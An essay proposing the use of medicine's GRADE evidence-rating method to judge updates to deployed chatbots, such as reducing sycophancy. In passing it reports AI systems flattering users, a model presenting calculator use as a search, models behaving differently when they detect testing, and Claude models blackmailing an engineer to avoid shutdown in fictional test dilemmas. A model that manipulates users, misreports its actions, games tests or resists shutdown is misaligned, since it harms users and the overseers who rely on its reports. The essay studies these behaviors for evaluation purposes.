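# Grading the evidence behind behavioral changes to deployed AI systems

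## Behavioral changes to AI systems and the GRADE method

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is medicine's standard method for rating how much to trust the evidence about a treatment, and for moving from that rating to a recommendation. Companies that run AI chatbots face similar decisions. They often change how a model behaves after millions of people have started using it, for example to make it less flattering or more careful with users in distress. They then have to judge from incomplete evidence whether the new version is better than the old one.

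Suppose users complain that a chatbot agrees with whatever they say, and the developer trains a new version. The new version scores well on the developer's standard tests, and in a small live experiment users rate it slightly higher than the old one. A specialist who has spent days talking to it thinks its manner is off but cannot say exactly why. The developer has to decide whether to release it. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, faced much the same mix of signals in April 2025 with an update to its GPT-4o model. It released the update and withdrew it days later.

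Nobody appears to have published a version of GRADE for decisions like this one. Applying it to AI models is therefore only a proposal, and any grades given to AI evidence below are unofficial illustrations.

### How developers change a model's behavior

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, when it learns to predict a very large body of text. Its tone, caution and readiness to disagree depend heavily on later training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two stages of this later training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

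The reward signals can track whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for model behavior, and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape the model's final behavior. A developer can therefore change a model's manner, deliberately or by accident, by adding a signal or reweighting the existing ones. For example, giving more weight to user approval may increase sycophancy, a model's tendency to please or agree with the user even when doing so is untruthful or against the user's interests.

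Some changes do not alter the trained model. A system prompt is a block of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that on January 22, 2026, the company changed the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant through the system prompt, which was meant to make the model more conversational. A filter is a separate program that checks the user's message or the model's reply and can block it. A router sends certain conversations to a different model. OpenAI has also combined routing with training. In October 2025 it trained GPT-5 Instant, with guidance from mental health experts, to recognize signs of distress and point people to crisis resources. Its router then sent sensitive conversations to that model when the user had selected a less suitable one.

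A behavioral change is a deliberate alteration of how a deployed model responds, made by further training, a new system prompt or added filters. Between January 22 and March 16, 2026, OpenAI announced four adjustments to the tone or style of its Instant models, the last of them to cut teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe". A panel that writes medical guidelines can sometimes wait years for a trial to finish, but a developer making changes this often decides with the evidence it can gather in weeks.

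### What a developer knows before and after a release

According to OpenAI's 2025 account, the company relied on four kinds of check before a release. Offline evaluations run the model on fixed sets of prompts. In spot checks, which the company informally calls "vibe checks", experienced staff have long conversations with the new model. Safety evaluations test for dangerous answers, and at that time the ones that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. A small A/B test randomly assigns some live users to the old or the new version and compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

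A developer can monitor a new version of a model after releasing it. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. The company had intended only to improve the length of the model's responses. The rise does not prove that the new version caused it, since the mix of users and questions also shifts from week to week. But returning to the earlier version, called a rollback, had little downside, and a developer can reasonably act on weaker evidence when an action has little downside and can be reversed.

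A newer kind of evidence falls between the fixed test set and the live experiment. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders then counted how often the replies showed any of 20 kinds of misbehavior. These rates served as a forecast, which the researchers checked by running the same graders on real traffic after the release.

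In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time when the true rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. OpenAI's usual test set of difficult prompts covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. On the categories that both methods covered, the simulation was right about the direction 92% of the time and the test set 54%, hardly better than chance. The test set is meant to stress a model and can still be useful for that, but it is a poor guide to whether a problem will become more or less common.

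The simulation also badly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. The forecast was fewer than 2 times per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was about 35. Across all 20 categories, Williams and colleagues could not show that their forecasts were more accurate than assuming the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Each replay also stops after a single reply, so it contains no reaction from a real user.

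Other companies use similar layers. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, tests changes to its customer service agents in simulated conversations before evaluating them live with customers. The simulation runs 100 conversations in under ten minutes. It replaces any tool that would change a customer's records with a stand-in, so it doesn't test side effects or the behavior of the bank's own systems. Nubank uses the simulation to screen out bad changes and bases the decision to deploy on customer outcomes.

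A developer may therefore have five or six kinds of evidence about one change that differ in design, in what they measure and in how often they have proved correct. Medical researchers faced the same problem and began by ranking study designs.

### From pyramids of evidence to GRADE

In 1979 the Canadian Task Force on the Periodic Health Examination, which advised on what doctors should look for in routine check-ups, sorted evidence into levels. Randomized controlled trials, in which chance decides who receives the treatment, ranked highest. Cohort and case-control studies, in which researchers observe people whose treatment they did not assign, ranked next, followed by comparisons between times or places with and without the treatment. The opinions of respected authorities ranked last. The task force also graded each recommendation from A to E based on the quality of the evidence.

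An evidence hierarchy ranks study methods by how much trust their results deserve. Medical writers have proposed more than 80 of them. Evidence-based medicine, a movement named at McMaster University in Canada in the early 1990s, made these hierarchies part of ordinary medical training, where they were usually drawn as a pyramid. The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine issued an influential one in 2000. It placed expert opinion at the lowest level, together with reasoning from physiology and laboratory research. Some philosophers think that ranking such reasoning so low wastes good knowledge about how treatments work.

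The case for ranking randomized trials highest is strong. Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues (2008), in *GRADE*, use hormone replacement therapy after menopause to warn guideline writers against neglecting the quality of their evidence. Observational studies had found less heart disease among women who took hormones, and many doctors recommended the therapy partly for that reason. Large randomized trials later did not find this protection. A likely explanation is that the women who chose hormones were healthier and better off to begin with. Random assignment tends to even out such differences, including those nobody has thought to measure.

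The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) lists several serious faults in these pyramids. Earlier grading systems, including the Canadian letters, did not separate the quality of the evidence from the strength of the recommendation. They did not show the judgments behind a grade, and they left out the values that patients place on different results. There were also too many systems, often out of date, so the same letter could mean different things in two guidelines. A pyramid that ranks studies by design alone also places a small, badly run trial on the wrong patients above a large, careful observational study. Some later hierarchies ranked poor trials one level lower, but they still graded studies one at a time, while a doctor needs to know what all the studies together show about a particular result.

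The GRADE working group formed in 2000 as an informal collaboration to fix this problem. More than 120 organizations in over 20 countries have endorsed the method or use it, according to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* But the group's members published so many papers over two decades that the guidance became poorly organized and partly out of date, as Guyatt (2025) concedes in *Why Core GRADE is needed*. Core GRADE, a simplified version published in seven articles in the medical journal *BMJ* in 2025, was written to address these problems.

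### The method in outline

A GRADE assessment begins with a four-part question, known as PICO, that specifies the population, intervention, comparison and outcomes. *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, Agoritsas et al., 2025) gives detailed guidance on writing one. The outcomes must matter to the people affected and include harms as well as benefits. A guideline panel marks each outcome as critical to the decision or important but not critical. Reviewers then search for all relevant studies and, for each outcome, estimate the size of the effect and its margin of error.

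Reviewers rate the certainty of evidence separately for each outcome, because the same studies can settle one outcome and leave another in doubt. For example, a trial may find out whether every patient survived, yet lose touch with half of them before anyone asks about their quality of life. Certainty of evidence means the reviewers' confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a chosen threshold or within a range. It has four levels, and Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give wording for each in *Core GRADE 2*. The right-hand column below applies their wording to an AI model as an illustration.

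| Certainty | Wording for a treatment | The same wording for a model update |
|---|---|---|
| High | It has an important benefit | The update reduces sycophancy by an important amount |
| Moderate | It likely has an important benefit | The update likely reduces sycophancy by an important amount |
| Low | It may have an important benefit | The update may reduce sycophancy by an important amount |
| Very low | We are very uncertain whether it has a benefit | We are very uncertain whether the update reduces sycophancy |

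Study design sets only the starting rating. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high. Evidence from non-randomized studies starts at low because the groups may differ in ways that remain after statistical adjustment (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Core GRADE 4*).

Five kinds of concern can then lower the rating, by one level or sometimes two:

- Risk of bias is the chance that flaws in a study's design or conduct pushed its result in one direction, as when patients in a pain trial know who received the drug.
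- Inconsistency means that studies of the same question disagree and nobody can explain why.
- Indirectness is a mismatch between the question the panel has to decide and the question the studies answered.
- Imprecision is uncertainty from random error.
- Publication bias arises when unwelcome results never appear in print. Guyatt and colleagues tell reviewers to suspect it when a body of evidence consists of small studies that industry paid for, a description that would also fit much of what AI developers publish about their own products.

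Reviewers can also rate evidence up, mostly when it comes from well-conducted non-randomized studies. They may do so when the effect is large or when there is a dose-response gradient, meaning that more of the treatment goes with more of the effect. The GRADE Working Group recognizes a third reason, which is that the remaining biases would have hidden the effect rather than produced it. A randomized trial with one serious flaw ends at moderate, and an observational study with a very convincing result can reach the same level. When a decision needs a single overall rating, the usual rule, given in BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*, is to take the lowest rating among the critical outcomes.

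The panel then makes a recommendation for or against, which is either strong or conditional (older texts say "weak"). The certainty of the evidence influences this choice but does not determine it. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of patients with inoperable lung cancer. Randomized trials show with high certainty that adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy lengthens life by a few months on average, but the chemotherapy is hard to bear. Patients would disagree about whether the extra months are worth it, so a panel may make only a conditional recommendation despite the excellent evidence. In some circumstances, a panel can also make a strong recommendation when certainty is low.

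Two competent panels using GRADE can disagree over whether a flaw is serious enough to lower the rating by a level, and Schünemann and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not remove the need for judgment. Its advantage over an evidence pyramid is that each panel has to write down which concern it acted on and why, so critics can see which judgments to challenge.

### A worked example: corticosteroids for pneumonia

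Guyatt and colleagues illustrate how to judge imprecision, one part of the GRADE method, with a review of randomized trials. The trials compared treatment with and without corticosteroids, a class of anti-inflammatory drug, in patients who had caught pneumonia outside hospital. The combined results showed 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients with corticosteroids. The 95% confidence interval, the range within which the true effect plausibly lies, ran from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. Doctors would therefore prevent one death for about every 34 patients they treat with corticosteroids, though the true number could plausibly be as low as 19 or as high as 167.

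These are absolute effects, and Core GRADE insists on them when the question is whether an effect is important. Reviewers obtain them from the relative risk, which is the risk with treatment divided by the risk without it:

absolute change in risk = baseline risk × (relative risk − 1)

A treatment that halves a risk has a relative risk of 0.5. It prevents 10 cases per 1,000 if the baseline risk is 2%, and 200 per 1,000 if the baseline is 40%. Likewise, the benefit of an update that halves how often a chatbot endorses a bad plan depends on how often the chatbot did so before.

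The evidence on corticosteroids comes from randomized trials, so it starts at high certainty. Whether it stays there depends on the threshold the reviewers choose. If they ask only whether the drugs reduce deaths at all, the threshold is zero and the whole interval lies on the side of benefit, so they do not rate down for imprecision. They may instead ask whether the reduction is large enough to matter, which requires a minimal important difference, the smallest change in an outcome that the affected people would consider important.

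If the panel sets the threshold at 10 fewer deaths per 1,000, the best estimate of 29 is well above it, but the interval extends down to 6, so the true benefit could be too small to count as important. The panel rates the evidence down one level, to moderate, and writes that corticosteroids likely produce an important reduction in deaths. If the threshold is 5 per 1,000, the entire interval lies above it, so the rating stays at high and the panel drops the word "likely". Both ratings assume that the other four concerns, which the example does not examine, give no reason to rate down. The trials and the numbers are the same in both cases, and the ratings differ because of the panel's judgment about how large a reduction in deaths is important, which it has to make openly.

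### The same question for a chatbot

A developer that wanted to make its chatbot less sycophantic could write its question in the same form. The chatbot entries are illustrative.

| Element | Corticosteroids | Reducing sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Patients with pneumonia caught outside hospital | People who ask a general-purpose chatbot for advice or for an opinion on their plans and beliefs |
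| Intervention | Corticosteroids | A version with retrained reward signals and a revised system prompt |
| Comparison | No corticosteroids | The version now in use, over the same weeks |
| Outcome | Death | Critical: users act on a harmful plan that the model endorsed; users come away with a false belief; users in distress meet coldness or needless contradiction. Important: users find the chatbot useful a month later |

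Each line requires a choice that a phrase like "make it less flattering" leaves unstated. The population excludes programmers who use the model to write code, for whom flattery may be a minor nuisance. The comparison has to cover the same weeks because the questions people ask a chatbot change with the news and the school year. The outcomes include a harm the change itself could cause, since a model trained to agree less may also contradict people who are right or who needed kindness.

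The number of users complicates the choice of threshold. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the update it withdrew in 2025, OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. An update that harmed one in 1,000 of them would harm 500,000 people, even though each user might consider the risk too small to matter. Core GRADE focuses on the care of individual patients, but a default setting for everyone is closer to a public health measure, which the *GRADE Handbook* also allows for.

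A developer could adopt this structure more easily than it could claim to use GRADE. The GRADE Working Group discourages "modified GRADE approaches" and expects anyone who claims to have used the method to consider every reason for rating up or down, rate each critical or important outcome, and base the evidence tables on systematic reviews. A company with only one live experiment and some private test scores would struggle to meet the last requirement because it has little literature to review.

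The structure is still somewhat useful when there is little evidence, as the developer in the opening example would find by comparing its evidence with the table. The live experiment recorded whether users liked the replies, which is evidence about usefulness but almost none about harmful plans or false beliefs. People often enjoy agreement, so a more sycophantic model could well have won that experiment. The offline tests measured the model's replies to fixed prompts, not what users went on to believe or do. The complaints are only about the old version. The specialist's unease may concern one of the critical outcomes, but the specialist gave no number or comparison. As an illustration, the overall rating could hardly be better than low, because it is set by the critical outcome with the weakest evidence, and none of the critical outcomes has direct evidence.

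## How strong each kind of evidence is to begin with

GRADE starts non-randomized studies at low certainty because of the kind of error that made hormone therapy look protective. A developer could make the same error by letting users choose between its usual chatbot and a less flattering version. Six months later, those who chose the blunter version might report fewer decisions they regret. But people who choose blunt advice may already be careful, and they might have had just as few regrets with the old version. The comparison adds two things together:

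observed difference = effect of the new version on those who chose it + difference between the groups if everyone had kept the old version

An analyst can try to remove the second term by comparing users of similar age, experience and habits, but this works only for traits that the developer has recorded accurately. Statisticians call what remains residual confounding, and Guyatt and colleagues consider it possible in every non-randomized study. Random assignment makes the second term zero on average, so the groups differ at the start only by chance, and a confidence interval can show how much chance might have affected the result.

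When a study follows only people who received the treatment, reviewers almost always lower its evidence from low to very low certainty, because nobody knows what would have happened to them without the treatment. Core GRADE makes an exception for harms that hardly ever occur without the treatment. One study of more than 97,000 people who had an outpatient colonoscopy found a perforated bowel in 0.85 per 1,000 within 30 days. Bowels rarely perforate on their own in such a short period, so the study provides high-certainty evidence of this harm without a comparison group.

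### Two causal questions

A behavioral change can help users only if it alters the model's replies and those replies lead to better outcomes. A developer needs different evidence for each step.

The easier question is whether the change alters the model's outputs. Medical researchers have to compare different people because a patient cannot be both treated and untreated at once. A developer can send the same message to the old and new versions as many times as it likes, and earlier attempts don't affect later ones. Each prompt therefore serves as its own comparison, so the second term in the equation is zero without any statistical adjustment.

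Some sources of error remain. If the developer ran the old version last year with another system prompt, the comparison also measures the effect of changing the prompt. A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. The 2026 International AI Safety Report describes this problem, and *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a reason to distrust published safety results. If the new version recognizes tests more often than the old one, its scores could improve without any change in how it treats real users. The comparison is also exact only for the first reply, because a user's second message depends on what the model wrote, so the two conversations soon contain different prompts.

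Finding out whether the altered outputs help people requires studying people, and confounding then returns unless the developer assigns the versions at random. Good evidence about the outputs is not enough, because a user who receives a franker reply might drop a bad plan or might take it to another chatbot that praises it. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI models that predict how their surroundings will change, makes a similar distinction. It treats evidence about a model's internals or predictions as a way to locate a defect, and calls for separate evidence that the defect affects decisions.

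### A starting level for each kind of evidence

The table proposes starting levels for both questions. They are illustrations, and a panel would still have to consider every reason to lower them.

| Kind of evidence | Did the outputs change? | Did people benefit? |
|---|---|---|
| User complaints and incident reports | Very low | Very low |
| Monitoring before and after a release | Low | Low |
| Expert hands-on testing | Rate with GRADE-CERQual | No direct evidence |
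| Offline evaluation of the new version, set against an old score | Low | No direct evidence |
| Same-prompt comparison of both versions | High | No direct evidence |
| A/B test | High | High, for the outcomes it records |
| Longer randomized trial | High | High |

A complaint with the conversation attached proves that the model gave a certain reply, but not that the new version gives such replies more often, because the number of complaints also depends on how many people use the chatbot and whether newspapers have written about it. The colonoscopy exception would occasionally apply. If the new version uses a strange phrase that the old one never used, the developer can blame the change without a comparison group. To learn how common the phrase is, the developer would still have to search a sample of all conversations. The colonoscopy researchers likewise needed the number of people who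 had undergone the procedure to calculate a rate. Harm to people is harder to attribute, because a user who quit a job after the chatbot praised the idea might have quit anyway.

An offline evaluation can start at low or high, depending on whether the developer reruns the old version. Comparing today's score with one from last spring is like comparing patients on a new cancer drug with patients treated years earlier, which Guyatt and colleagues regard as almost always at high risk of bias. The developer can fix this at little expense by running the old version again on the same prompts with the same settings. OpenAI's simulated deployment also becomes a same-prompt comparison if both versions continue the same recorded conversations, and its prompts are more realistic than those in most test sets. Neither method involves users, so both can provide only indirect evidence about benefit, through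 surrogate outcomes.

A/B tests start at high because the developer assigns users to versions at random. But random assignment protects against bias only when the comparison includes everyone assigned, such as a count of how many users in each group returned the next week. Thumbs-up ratings come only from users who choose to click, and a version that gives blunter answers might change who clicks. If annoyed users of the new version leave without rating anything, its average rating could even rise. Medical reviewers call this missing outcome data and list it among the most important sources of bias in randomized trials.

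Longer randomized trials could measure what users believe or do months later. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for trials that randomly give people access to an AI system and measure the effect on them. It warns that people in the control group may use AI anyway, that colleagues or classmates may share what they get from it, and that the developer may update the model partway through. It suggests precautions such as monitoring use, randomizing whole teams where people influence one another, and keeping the same model version throughout the study.

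Fixing the version would be awkward for a company that adjusts its models' tone as often as OpenAI does. A six-month trial would have to keep some users on a version that everyone else had stopped using, and the company might replace both versions before the result arrived. The guidelines also focus on the effect of using AI at all. A change of tone will probably have a smaller effect, so a trial would need more people to detect it. For most updates, a developer will therefore have, at best, same-prompt comparisons and a short A/B test. It should reserve long trials for behavior it expects to keep adjusting for years, such as sycophancy.

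### Rating what expert testers find

A specialist who finds a model's manner "off" has noticed something that no test was designed to measure. GRADE-CERQual (Confidence in the Evidence from Reviews of Qualitative research), a related method from the GRADE Working Group, rates findings from interviews, observation and similar studies, such as what parents think of the information they receive about vaccines. It suits the specialist's observation better than an evidence pyramid, where it would be dismissed as expert opinion.

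Lewin, Bohren and colleagues (2018), in *Applying GRADE-CERQual to qualitative evidence synthesis findings*, explain how to reach an overall rating. Every finding starts at high confidence, on the view that it reasonably represents the phenomenon unless something weakens that assumption. Reviewers then look for concerns of four kinds, which *Health workers’ perceptions and experiences of using mHealth technologies*, a review that applied the method, defines roughly as follows:

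- Methodological limitations are problems in how researchers designed or carried out the studies.
- Coherence is how well the finding fits the data behind it.
- Adequacy is how rich and plentiful the data are.
- Relevance is how far the data apply to the setting in question.

A serious concern typically lowers the rating by at least one level, and several smaller ones can do the same. Lewin and colleagues advise against adding up numerical scores, which would look more precise than the judgments behind them. One of their examples comes from a review of how health workers treat women during childbirth. The finding that women experienced physical force kept its high rating despite moderate flaws in the studies' methods, because 15 studies from ten countries supported it. The finding that some women were physically restrained rested on two studies with little detail, and the reviewers rated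 it very low.

A developer could ask several testers to work separately, save the conversations that troubled them and write down what they noticed. A colleague would then look for findings that recur across their notes, such as "The new version praises a plan before asking anything about it." At least two people should discuss the rating, as Lewin and colleagues recommend. The lone specialist who could not say what was wrong provided clearly inadequate data, and may have had my-side bias if they knew which version was new. A panel might reasonably rate the specialist's finding very low.

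But a very low rating here should not reassure anyone. Lewin and colleagues stress that thin data do not mean a phenomenon is uncommon, since perhaps nobody has looked for it properly. The sensible response is to bring in more testers, which may take only a few days.

High confidence also has a narrower meaning in CERQual than in the rest of GRADE. It means that the finding describes something real, but it does not establish how often the behavior occurs or whether the update caused it. CERQual was built for findings drawn from many studies, and one company's testers provide something closer to a single study. I would therefore use it to decide which of the testers' findings deserve a same-prompt comparison, where the developer can count how often each version behaves as the testers described.

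### Risk of bias in tests of AI models

In Core GRADE, reviewers judge whether each study is at low or high risk of bias. Much of the checklist for randomized trials concerns blinding, meaning whether patients, doctors, data collectors, outcome assessors and analysts knew who received the treatment. In tests of AI models, the outcome assessor is often another AI model that reads and scores the replies.

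AI graders have biases. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families choose the better of two replies, in 9,312 judgments. Each family's replies received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from that family's grader than from the other graders. Swapping the order of the replies had an even larger effect, changing which reply the graders picked in 55.4% of cases. These were older open models, so the exact figures may not hold for current graders.

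Labels can also sway a grader. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten newer models to rate sets of story ingredients that models had picked from a fixed list. Without labels, the graders showed no general preference for their own selections after the researchers accounted for quality and excluded two graders that gave almost everything similar scores. But sets labeled as the grader's own work scored 0.29 to 0.57 points higher on a seven-point scale than sets labeled as another model's, whether or not the label was true.

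The two results are compatible because Chae and colleagues removed the models' own writing from the test, while Awuni and colleagues kept it and found that graders favored text they could easily predict. A developer that uses its old model to grade the new one may therefore give the old one an advantage, even if it hides the models' names. It can reduce the risk by hiding the names, showing each pair in both orders and using graders from several model families.

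Test questions that leak into training data cause a different bias. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an experiment on four public models in which researchers let each model keep writing after it had answered a question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then reproduced other questions from the same tests, with their answers. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked questions, its average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last of the four. This penalty is harsh because the model might have solved some of those problems without having seen them.

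Leaked test questions distort a comparison less when both models have seen them. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared 47 older models on original and reworded questions, and no model moved more than three places in the ranking. But a model that other researchers had deliberately trained on the questions of one mathematics test fell 17 places when the wording changed.

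Two versions of one chatbot usually share their pre-training, so test leaks from that stage should largely cancel out when the versions are compared. Later training can still favor the new version. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports results on 63 computer tasks for Kimi-K3.1-Pro and its predecessor, Kimi-K3. An automatic grader found that the newer model stated scoring rules that weren't in its instructions on nine tasks, while the older model did so on one. A sycophancy test could fail in the same way if the developer trained the new version on conversations that closely resemble the test prompts. Fresh prompts, written after training and kept away from the training team, would guard against this.

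Staff who know which version is new may see the improvement they hope for. Reviewers should ask which way such a bias would push the result. Guyatt and colleagues describe malaria trials in which doctors knew which patients were taking an extra drug. This knowledge should have made the doctors more likely to report side effects in those patients, but the trials found no increase, so the reviewers did not lower their rating of the evidence. Similarly, if a team eager to release an update reports that the update made the model more sycophantic, the team's eagerness is no reason to doubt the report.

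The panel must then consider the evidence as a whole. In trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the drugs shortened hospital stays by 1.0 day in the studies at low risk of bias and by 4.4 days in those at high risk. The reviewers used only the low-risk studies and did not lower the rating. If the two groups had shown similar results, the reviewers would have used all the studies. A developer with both blind and unblinded test results could follow the same rule if the blind tests make up a substantial part of the evidence.

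### Results that nobody publishes

Good studies can still mislead if unfavorable ones go unpublished. Guyatt and colleagues cite an investigation of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA considered 38 of them positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared positive, while the FDA considered only 38 of all 74 (51%) positive.

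The investigators could work this out because the FDA had a list of the trials. Outsiders seem to have no comparable list of the tests that AI developers run. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organizations had reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half of cases. Outsiders can therefore rarely check whether developers hide bad results, though these findings don't prove that they do.

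A developer deciding about its own update can see its unpublished results, so publication bias matters less. But it can still deceive itself if, for example, a team tries ten measures of sycophancy and shows the release committee only the two that improved. Core GRADE treats this selective reporting as a risk of bias in the study. The team can prevent it by writing down its measures before seeing any results and reporting all of them.

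Outside readers need a stricter rule. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that authors either publish the materials behind a safety claim or show them to reviewers in confidence. If they can do neither, they may mention the result as context but may not use it to justify a release. In GRADE's terms, this would cap the certainty of evidence that nobody outside the company can inspect.

### Existing evidence rankings for AI

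Several groups have already ranked evidence about AI, usually to inform other decisions. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks evidence on whether AI makes biological attacks more likely. It places theoretical arguments lowest, followed by tests of models, experiments that measure whether people do better in a real laboratory with AI's help, and actual incidents. SecureBio gives striking demonstrations no level of their own because it regards them mainly as a way to communicate other evidence.

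Incidents rank highest in that ranking and lowest in the table above because the two grade evidence for different questions. One clear case could show that AI can help an attacker, but it could not show that a new chatbot version causes more harm than the old one. Even for attacks, SecureBio concedes that investigators would struggle to prove that the attacker needed the AI.

A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, and a large laboratory experiment costs millions, so SecureBio suggests running a few such experiments, finding out which test scores track their results, and relying on those tests for later models. A chatbot developer could do the same with one long trial of a less sycophantic version.

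*The Evidence Ladder* (2025) covers AI systems that judge people, such as those that screen job applicants. Its five levels, from lowest to highest, are the developer's own laboratory tests, simulations and checks on past cases, independent audits, monitored field trials, and certification with continuing review. Higher-stakes uses require higher levels. The ladder is useful for considering whose lives the evidence covers, but a field trial can reach the fourth level without a comparison group. Under GRADE, such a trial would rate very low as evidence of benefit. The ladder also combines the strength of the evidence with the stakes of the decision, which are separate in GRADE.

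The 2026 guidelines for randomized trials rank openness instead of study design. At their four levels, from lowest to highest, researchers disclose what they did, share their data and materials, have an independent party verify them, and have others repeat the analysis or the study. A badly designed trial could be completely open, so a panel would need to judge its design separately.

*Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to GRADE for AI research. It reviews 2,289 studies of routing, the methods that decide which model, or which part of a model, should handle an input. The reviewers adapted GRADE's five reasons for rating down evidence, and rated the evidence low or very low for every claim that one family of methods outperforms another. They judged 38% of the studies' comparisons to be at high risk of bias. Only 25% of the studies reported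 repeated runs or a margin of error for their main comparisons, and 95% of the studies built on pre-trained language models did not address leaked test questions.

Same-prompt comparisons can still start at high despite these ratings, because a developer can run two versions under identical conditions, whereas Mai and colleagues were comparing results across studies that had each chosen their own baselines and tests. Their review does show why the starting level needs a clear rule. Comparative claims start at low in its methods section, but all findings start at high in the caption of its ratings table. One comparative claim has several listed concerns and ends at low, which makes sense if it started at high and lost two levels, but if it started at low, those concerns did not lower its rating.

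## Rating down for indirectness

A developer can run a flawless comparison of two versions of an AI system and still learn little about its users if the prompts, setup or measured outcomes differ from those relevant to its decision. This is indirectness, one of GRADE's five reasons for rating down evidence. In *Core GRADE 5*, Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025) advise reviewers to write down the PICO (population, intervention, comparator and outcome) of the decision, called the target PICO, and compare it with the PICO of the studies as researchers actually carried them out. If researchers meant to enroll all kinds of patients in a trial but enrolled only low-risk ones, the evidence is direct for low-risk patients and indirect for the rest.

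For each element that differs, reviewers judge how likely it is that the size of the effect would also differ substantially. They lower the rating only if that is likely, normally by one level. They may take off two levels, usually when the studies measured a surrogate outcome, which is an easily measured stand-in, that is only loosely connected to the outcome people care about.

The table shows how often each element should lead to rating down in medicine, according to Core GRADE. The last column adds the equivalent mismatch for a chatbot.

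| Element | Likelihood of rating down | Medical example | Chatbot example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Low | Adults instead of children | Test prompts instead of real users' messages, or English instead of other languages |
| Intervention | Intermediate | A different dose, or patients who stop taking the drug | An earlier version, or the bare model without its tools |
| Comparison | Substantial | An inferior older drug | A retired model instead of the version now in use |
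| Outcome | High | Bone density instead of fractures | Thumbs-up ratings, return visits or a test score instead of users' welfare |

The ratings for intervention, comparison and outcome seem about right for chatbots. The rating for population looks too low.

### Do differences in population matter more for language models?

According to Core GRADE, population differences are likely to matter little because a treatment's relative effect is usually similar across patients. If a drug cuts the risk of a stroke by a quarter in people aged 50, it will probably cut it by about a quarter in people aged 70, even though the older group starts with a higher risk. Reviewers therefore don't usually rate down the evidence just because the patients in a trial were younger or healthier than the patients the review is about.

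A chatbot's population consists of people and the messages they send. The developer trains the model on some messages, tests it on others, and then releases it to users who write about other topics. The developer needs to know whether an update that improves replies to the test prompts also improves replies to these users to a similar degree.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to reduce misbehavior in its Claude models. In tests using fictional dilemmas, the models had sometimes behaved badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but its rate of misbehavior on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example replies also reasoned about the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about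 3%, and a larger set of such examples brought it down to about 1%.

Training on dilemmas like those in the test nearly eliminated misbehavior on the test, but did not reduce it on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of misconduct. The researchers had more success with conversations in which the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, although these looked quite unlike the test. About 3 million tokens (word fragments) of these conversations improved the test result as much as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the resulting model also did better on an audit. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the company had trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those Sonnet 4.5 was trained on.

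In GRADE's terms, the same intervention had a large effect in one population of prompts and no visible effect in another. One company ran these experiments, mostly on its mid-sized and small models, and also designed the audits. Still, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes this problem as common at Anthropic. It reports that alignment training, which is meant to give a model good values and conduct, "often generalizes poorly", and that work on Claude's character frequently affects its behavior in only a limited range of situations.

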